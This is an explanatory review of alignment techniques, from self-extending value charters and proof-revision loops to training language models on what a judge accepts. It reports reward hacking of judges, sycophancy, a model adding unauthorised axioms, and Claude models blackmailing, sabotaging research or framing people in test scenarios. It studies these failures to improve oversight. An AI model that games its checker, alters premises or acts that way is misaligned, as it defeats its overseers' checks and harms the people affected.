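One proposal for aligning AI systems would apply repeated inference to a whole charter of values. People write the first principles, and a language model generates more in the same spirit. A filter keeps those that the existing charter supports strongly enough, and another component scores how well an AI system's behaviour fits the charter. The charter keeps growing to cover new situations and close loopholes before the AI system can exploit them.

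A charter can drift from its original meaning because each addition can help justify the next. A charter that begins with respect for autonomy might gain "confused refusals do not express autonomy", then "staff need not follow the refusals of confused patients", and finally "staff need not ask confused patients what they want". Each principle resembles the one before, but the last no longer reflects the original concern for the patient. If each step had an independent 95% chance of preserving the charter's meaning, 20 steps would preserve it only about 36% of the time.

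Comparing every addition with the original charter as well as the latest version would reduce this risk. Beisbart and colleagues' model has a similar safeguard because it always measures faithfulness against the starting commitments.

The proposal includes a test that removes some principles and checks whether the rest would still prevent violations of the removed ones. This can reveal gaps, but a bad principle that appears in several versions would pass. According to the proposal, the original charter may also contain too little information to determine what people want, much as a low-resolution image can be enlarged into many different detailed pictures.

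### Safeguards within a loop

Designers can limit these problems in several ways, each of which leaves some errors undetected.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed premises | A premise added to complete the proof | A premise that was false or mistranslated from the start |
| A log of every added premise | An addition that a reviewer finds implausible | An addition that fits the reviewer's own bias |
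| Trying to prove the opposite | A loop that can justify either verdict | A bias that affects both attempts |
| A stopping rule | Rounds that do nothing or cause harm | An argument that was bad before revision |

Telling a model not to change the premises isn't enough, as GPT-5's added axioms show. A separate program should compare the premises before and after each round and reject any unauthorised change. Keeping the premises fixed can also reduce accuracy, however. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 70% to 91% of the models' definite answers were right when they worked from a fixed translation, compared with 94% to 98% when they wrote the translation and proof together. The researchers suggest that the models may have compensated for translations they couldn't go back and correct. A better design might let the model request changes for a person to approve.

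To make such approval possible, a log should record each new premise and the failed step that prompted it. A doctor can then see that "every refusal binds" was added only after a proof had failed. Automatic tests can remove some bad additions before the doctor reviews them. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes a theorem-prover loop, modelled on reflective equilibrium, that tests each extended argument for validity, consistency and circularity. A circularity test should catch an axiom that merely restates the conclusion, but it would not catch "every refusal binds".

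Trying to prove the opposite would expose that premise more effectively. Kim and colleagues asked models to prove each conclusion both true and false. On one dataset of 203 problems, both attempts succeeded for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and prompt. Most of these problems were faulty, and excluding them left 0 to 4. Double successes would probably be more common in ethics, where the premises are easier to dispute. In the fever case, a double success would show the doctor that the verdict depends on whether a confused refusal counts. If only one attempt succeeds, the evidence is weaker, because a model biased towards treatment may be better at finding premises for it.

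Models are poor at deciding when to stop revising. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that when the loop ended on a model's own approval, the model usually approved its first draft. In *RefineBench* (2025), most models stopped after three or four turns, while their answers were still inadequate. Designers can set a fixed limit instead. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) uses three rounds because quality levelled off at about that point.

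Hammar and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, weigh the expected improvement from another round against its drawbacks when deciding whether to continue. For moral arguments, those drawbacks should include the risk of damaging a good argument. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, the third round on e-SNLI corrected no translations and broke some, reducing the share of correct ones from 64% to 63%.

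The expected improvement is harder to estimate in ethics, because a higher score may only mean that the argument has become more persuasive. A simpler rule would be to stop when an earlier draft reappears or the proof needs a new moral premise. The doctor would then receive the last draft that used only approved premises, along with any new premise the proof needed.

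## Training a proposer on what its checker accepts

Many developers train the proposer on the checker's decisions. The proposer writes answers, the checker accepts some, and the next version of the proposer learns from the accepted ones. Unlike revising an argument, this changes the model itself. After enough rounds, the checker's preferences affect everything the proposer writes, including answers that no checker sees.

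### How selection works

Suppose 20% of a model's arguments about feverish patients are confident in tone and 80% are hedged. The checker accepts 60% of the confident ones and 50% of the hedged ones. Out of 1,000 arguments, 120 confident and 400 hedged ones pass, so confident arguments make up 23% of the next version's training data. If that version writes in the same proportions, the next round starts from 23%.

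The pattern is easiest to see in odds, here the ratio of confident to hedged arguments. Each round multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If $x_t$ is the share of confident arguments after $t$ rounds, then

$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t} = \frac{0.2}{0.8}\times 1.2^{\,t}$$

| Rounds of training | Confident arguments |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 20 | 91% |

The formula applies whether or not confident arguments are better. Their spread is an improvement if they pass more often because they are sounder, but it is drift if the checker accepts them more often only because of their tone.

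The calculation assumes that each version reproduces the accepted mix exactly, that developers add no other training data, and that the two acceptance rates never change. The last assumption is the weakest, because both rates are averages over arguments that differ in many other ways, and training changes those other features too.

Developers train this way because, by the same arithmetic, it can raise the share of good arguments a proposer produces. If a checker accepts 90% of good arguments and 20% of bad ones, each round multiplies the odds that an argument is good by 4.5. A proposer whose arguments are 20% good at the start reaches 53% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

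Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar result for reinforcement learning, where each accepted answer earns a reward. Let $p$ now be the share of bad answers, with $a$ and $f$ again the rates at which the checker accepts good and bad ones. Then $p$ changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{a-f}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only $a-f$ can change the sign. If it is positive, bad answers die out, and a noisy checker merely slows this down. If it is negative, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the checks on a programming task and found the boundary where the formula puts it, at $a=f$.

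Their model has two less welcome implications for ethics. Among equally good answers, the one most common at the start eventually crowds out the rest. There may be two sound arguments for treating the feverish patient, one from the patient's lack of competence and one from what the patient would have wanted if lucid, and training would tend to leave only one. Selection also can't produce an answer that the proposer never gives. If the proposer never suggests waiting an hour for the fever to break, rewarding its best arguments won't teach it to.

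Noise only slows learning if the proposer can't exploit the checker's errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly just slow learning, whereas errors that a proposer can learn to trigger may cause progress to stall or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. It also found that a checker's accuracy shifts as the proposer improves, so $f$ isn't constant, and $a$ may not stay well above $f$ even if it starts there.

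Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured such a shift on school mathematics problems. A model judged its own answers without an answer key and trained on its preferences. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that was correct stayed near 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning at length. The gap between the two shares was much smaller when the model could reason at length and got most problems right. This fits the fact that the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, since those are the only answers a judge can overrate.

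### Training on self-judged moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran the closest test in ethics. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma-4 on moral arguments that the model itself judged, and hypothesized that a model rewarded for arguing well would also learn to judge well.

They took the dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma-4 model extracted 185 candidates and wrote each one as logical formulas: a premise $P$ describing the situation, and two duties, $D_1$ and $D_2$. The solver Z3 then tested whether

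1. $P$ and $D_1$ can be true together,
2. $P$ and $D_2$ can be true together, and
3. $P$, $D_1$ and $D_2$ cannot all be true together.

The 156 dilemmas that passed all three tests went into training. The tests were meant to remove cases with an easy compromise, because a model could earn rewards by recommending the compromise instead of addressing the conflict.

Such formulas are easy to get wrong. The instructions to the larger model include a worked example about a man who steals bread for a starving child. Its premise includes three facts: the child is starving, there is no legal way to get food, and the man stole the bread. The second duty is that the bread is not stolen, which contradicts the premise, so the example fails the second test. Deleting the theft from the premise would repair it.

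Even a correct set of formulas shows only that the duties conflict. The formulas treat both duties as absolute, so they can't express that saving a child outweighs respecting a baker's property. Z3 therefore can't determine which duty should take priority, and it did not check the model's answers. The judge alone determined which resolutions earned rewards. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that soft constraints in MaxSMT, a relative of MAX-SAT that handles richer formulas, could make priorities explicit, though someone would still have to choose the weights.

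### Eight answers and 56 comparisons

The researchers paired each dilemma with five ethical frameworks (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which gave 780 prompts. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared all 28 pairs in both orders, with a tie if the order changed its choice. From these 56 judgments, a program estimated a strength $s_i$ for each answer, using

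$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu\, e^{s_j}}$$

The parameter $\nu$ is greater than 1 and allows for ties. With $\nu = 1.5$, for example, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. An answer's reward was its strength, minus a penalty if it was long compared with the rest of its group. Training then made the answer more likely if its reward was above the average of the other seven, and less likely if it was below.

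When the judge reached a decision about human-written arguments, it usually agreed with crowdworkers. The larger Gemma-4 also agreed with three experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other, but it didn't judge anything during training. Nobody compared either judge's decisions with people's decisions on the trained model's own arguments.

That gap matters because the judge behaved differently on the model's own answers. Its overall preference followed rhetoric most closely on human-written text, but on the model's answers it followed dialectic (settling the disagreement) most closely and rhetoric least. Validating a judge on one kind of text may therefore be weak evidence of its reliability on another.

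### More consistent, but not better

Between the first and second pass through the dilemmas, the model's style changed much as the selection model predicts. "Must" and "should", which the judge rewarded more than any other measured feature, became far more common. Words like "because" and "though" became rarer. Across features, the correlation between how much the judge rewarded a feature and how much its use increased was 0.61.

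Bullet points became more common although the judge slightly disfavoured them, and the visible answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The penalty is based only on how the eight answers compare with each other, so growth that all eight share goes unpenalised.

The researchers then tested the model on questions unlike its training dilemmas.

| Result | Before training | After training |
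| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict changed when the options were reordered (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sided with the narrator, whichever side was narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more direct and less sensitive to the order of the options, but about as sycophantic as before. If a daughter complains that her brother wants their feverish father treated against his will, and the brother complains that she would let him die, a sycophantic model agrees with whichever of them is asking. A related fault is accepting the user's framing. If the daughter asks, "Dad has made his decision, so how do I get the nurses to respect it?", she is assuming that he was competent to decide, and a good adviser would first ask whether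 he was.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise available is the one in the prompt. This explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

Some of these results are firmer than others. The model scored its own acceptance of framing. When the larger Gemma-4 scored the same answers, the rate also rose, from 54.3% to 58.6%, but the two judges' estimates of how common it is differ widely. The fall on fables doesn't depend on a judge model and is statistically clear, but choosing the moral that a fable is meant to teach is partly reading comprehension, and a model could get worse at it without giving worse advice about patients. The data are therefore stronger evidence that moral judgment did not improve than that it got worse.

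Consistency also improved without training. Four chosen examples in the prompt cut changes under reordering to 2.1% and sycophancy to 26.8%, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. Four random examples cut changes under reordering to 4.3%, but raised acceptance of framing to 81.4%. A designer who measured only changes under reordering would have approved both sets of examples despite the increased acceptance of framing.

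### What happened to the judge

The proposer and the judge were the same model, so training changed the judge as well. On pairs of human-written arguments that it could decide both before and after training, it agreed with people about equally often (82.4% before, 82.2% after). But it left 47.3% of all pairs undecided, up from 33.5%, mostly because its preference more often changed with the order of the two arguments. Training therefore made the model a less steady judge, even though it became a steadier adviser. If the same happened on the model's own arguments, the training signal also weakened, because undecided pairs count as ties.

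Two further runs each changed one part of the design. The main run rewarded only the visible answer, not the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. One variant rewarded both, and the other replaced the novels with synthetic dilemmas. Both variants were about as consistent under reordering as the main run but more sycophantic, by 3.7 and 4.6 percentage points. The model trained on synthetic dilemmas picked up most of the same commanding style at nearly full strength, so the style evidently came from the judge and not from nineteenth-century prose. Rewarding the reasoning too recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points lost on fables, but raised acceptance of the user's framing by another 5.8 points.

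The researchers trained each configuration only once. Their confidence intervals cover variation between test questions, not between training runs, so the differences between the three runs could partly be luck. The main finding is less likely to be luck because it appeared in all three. The experiment can't show whether self-judging was to blame, because no run used a separate, fixed judge. A fixed judge that also favored "must" might have produced the same model.

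### Where repeated selection leads

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a general version of the confidence example. In their set-up, a model produces $K$ outputs, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The person is more likely to pick outputs with a higher reward $r(x)$. When $K$ is large, the probability of output $x$ changes from $p_t(x)$ to

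$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

so $e^{r(x)}$ does the work that the acceptance rates did before. If developers train only on the picks, the model converges on the highest-reward outputs that it could already produce at the start, and everything else disappears. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to how much the rewards vary, so it shrinks as the outputs become more alike.

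A checker doesn't need an obvious preference to cause this. In one experiment, researchers selected generated pictures by how confidently a classifier could recognise them as one of ten kinds of object. Although the rule favoured no particular kind, the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the shares of the ten kinds grew increasingly unequal. A moral checker that rewarded clarity might similarly favour arguments from rules over arguments from relationships, just because rules are easier to state clearly.

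Adding original data in every round limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model then stays within a fixed distance of where it started, provided the picks make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. The confidence example shows what this costs. If half of each round's data comes from the original model, the share of confident arguments follows

$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac12(0.2) + \tfrac12\cdot\frac{0.6\,x_t}{0.6\,x_t + 0.5\,(1-x_t)}$$

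and settles at about 23% instead of climbing towards 100%. But the same mixture also holds back real improvement. With the checker that accepts 90% of good arguments and 20% of bad ones, the share of good arguments levels off at about 51%. Original data written by careful people would be a better anchor than the first model's output, since more of it would be good.

### When an imperfect checker helps

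Whether the model improves depends on what the checker gets wrong. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simple statistical setting, linear regression. A model estimates unknown quantities $\theta^\star$, generates data from its estimate, and retrains on the data that a checker accepts. The checker has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts a data point if it is close enough to what $\theta_c$ predicts.

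One round can help even if the checker is slightly wrong. Filtering removes some of the random error in the first estimate but pulls the estimate towards the checker's belief. The model improves when the first effect is larger, which requires a fairly accurate checker and plenty of accepted data. Over many rounds, the pull wins. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the estimate and $\theta_c$ after $k$ rounds. Then

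$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + \text{noise}$$

where $\rho$ is less than 1 and the noise vanishes if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter checker gets the model there faster but doesn't change the destination.

As an invented example, suppose a proposer has to learn how much weight a confused refusal deserves, from 0 to 100. The right answer is 30, the checker's belief is 40, and the proposer starts at 10. If each round halves the distance to the checker's belief, the estimates are:

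| Round | Proposer's estimate | Distance from the right answer | Distance from the checker's belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Eventually | 40 | 10 | 0 |

The proposer is most accurate after two rounds, when its error is smaller than the checker's. It then gets worse while moving steadily closer to the checker's estimate, so the checker's scores would not show the decline. It still ends up more accurate than it began, because the checker's error of 10 is smaller than the proposer's original error of 20. A proposer that started at 35 would have ended up less accurate than it began.

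Experiments with real models broadly agree. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own output that a checker rated most realistic. With a strong checker, the images improved quickly and then levelled off close to the quality of a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. With weak checkers they levelled off early or got worse, and with no checker they deteriorated badly. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) found that on arithmetic tasks, the new model surpassed the one that had generated its training data once the checker reached about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 means random selection and 1 means perfect selection.

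The argument so far assumes that there is a right answer. Yi and colleagues concede that language may have no single true model to recover, and in ethics people disagree about what the right answer is. The result about where training takes the proposer is still useful in ethics. If one doctor thinks confused refusals deserve some weight and another thinks they deserve none, a proposer trained on each doctor's approvals should drift towards that doctor's view, and each doctor would then think the other's model was getting worse.

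When the only checker is the proposer's agreement with itself, training makes the proposer settle on its initial majority answer, as *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model trained this way for long enough gave nearly the same final answer to every question. Its accuracy collapsed even though its agreement with itself rose sharply.

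### Teaching Claude to explain its choices

Anthropic had much better results when it trained Claude on ethical reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

In the first experiment, Claude generated thousands of scenarios similar to the test, and a judge model kept the responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on about 10,000 of these responses lowered the rate only to 15%. Filtering with the company's preference model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer, did even worse, probably because that model judged conduct poorly in such scenarios.

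In the next version, the researchers added instructions that encouraged Claude to think about its values while it wrote the responses, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both the old and new responses, but in the new ones it usually explained the ethical considerations too. Training on the new responses lowered the misbehaviour rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

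Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of advice conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In the conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so nothing prompts the AI to act itself. The model trained on them also did better on a broad automated audit of its behaviour. Training on the test-like scenarios had improved test scores without a comparable improvement on held-out audits. This is arguably worse than no improvement, because it makes the original test less able to detect the problem.

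The most important step in producing the advice data was having Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrite the response to fit. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

This helps explain why filtering did so little. A filter can only choose among responses the proposer already writes, and most of those contained little ethical reasoning even when the conduct was fine. Rewriting gives the proposer better responses to learn from. The constitution also provided a standard that stayed the same as the model's weights changed.

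The two studies differ in too many ways to conclude that Anthropic's approach succeeded where De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' failed because of the written standard. Anthropic used larger models and trained them to imitate finished examples, while the Gemma-4 model learned from rewards over many steps. Their tests also differed. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't blackmail an engineer, so Kutasov and colleagues could measure progress without settling any contested moral question. Their results show that training on reasons can improve conduct in unfamiliar situations, but not that it leads to better verdicts on close cases like the feverish patient. The researchers also stress that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios.

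### Freezing the checker or training it too

A frozen checker at least applies the same standard throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports encouraging results with a judge whose confidence was adjusted once, on answers from four other models, and then left unchanged. The judge stayed accurate as the proposer's answers changed, and its average reward never exceeded the proposer's true accuracy.

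But freezing the checker doesn't stop a proposer from finding its weak points. When Zhou applied the original, untrained judge to the later answers, it accepted far more of the wrong ones than before. The type of judge may matter. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every proposer eventually earned nearly the highest possible score from the judge that trained it. A separate, stronger judge confirmed the improvement only when the training judge had reasoned before scoring.

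Training the checker along with the proposer is meant to help the checker keep up with new kinds of answers. This can work, as in *J-Zero* (2026), where a judge trained this way improved slightly on a fixed benchmark, from 92.6% to 94.0%. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the two parts may settle into a new way of gaming the reward together, and it treats outside data on human preferences as necessary.

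A programming experiment has limited relevance to this choice. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, rewarded two copies of a model with the same fixed tests and also trained one copy to compare and repair programs. After five rounds, the copy with the extra training had drifted about 34 times as far from the original model as the other copy, by a standard measure. It solved 77.1% of unseen problems, against 79.6% for both the other copy and the original. This is weak evidence about training a model to judge, because nearly all of the extra training was on repair and each kind of training was run only once. A firmer finding is that the copy with the extra training had a rising pass rate on its training problems even though it did worse on unseen ones.

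Outside checkers can also share the proposer's mistakes. In Zhou's experiment, judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, and more than half still passed when three families all had to agree. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposer's did work. A moral checker could do the same by recording a verdict on the feverish patient before reading the argument. The protection would be weaker, because a judge that gets an arithmetic problem wrong will rarely reach the proposer's wrong number, but "treat or don't treat" has only one wrong verdict for both to reach.

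### Human judgments and fixed cases

Fresh human judgments are the most direct way to find out whether $f$, the false acceptance rate, has risen. After each round, a hospital could have doctors assess a random sample of new arguments without knowing which ones the checker had accepted. The sample needs to be fairly large. If the doctors find 100 bad arguments and the checker accepted 20 of them, $f$ could easily be anywhere from about 12% to 28%, so a rise from 20% to 25% would probably go undetected.

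People's standards can also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose preferences change in response to the system they are judging, and identifies preference drift and a loss of diversity as the risks. Doctors who read the proposer's confident arguments every day may come to expect that tone. Some assessors should therefore be people who don't use the system.

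Fixed test cases don't drift, so developers can use them to compare the tenth version with the first. The cases have to stay out of training, and preferably out of the prompts that developers use to generate training data, or they will have the same problem as Anthropic's test-like scenarios. Even hidden cases become less reliable if developers keep choosing whichever version scores best on them. A hospital could keep a second set and use it only before releasing a new version. The cases also set the standard, so a set written by one group of doctors will preserve that group's mistakes along with its good judgment.

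Finally, the cases should measure consistency and correctness separately. For the feverish patient, the verdict should stay the same if the options are reordered or the other sibling tells the story, but it should change if the patient is lucid. A model that always recommends treatment passes the first two tests and fails the third. If the checker's scores and the consistency scores rise for several rounds while scores on the third test stay flat or fall, the developers should stop training and return to an earlier version.
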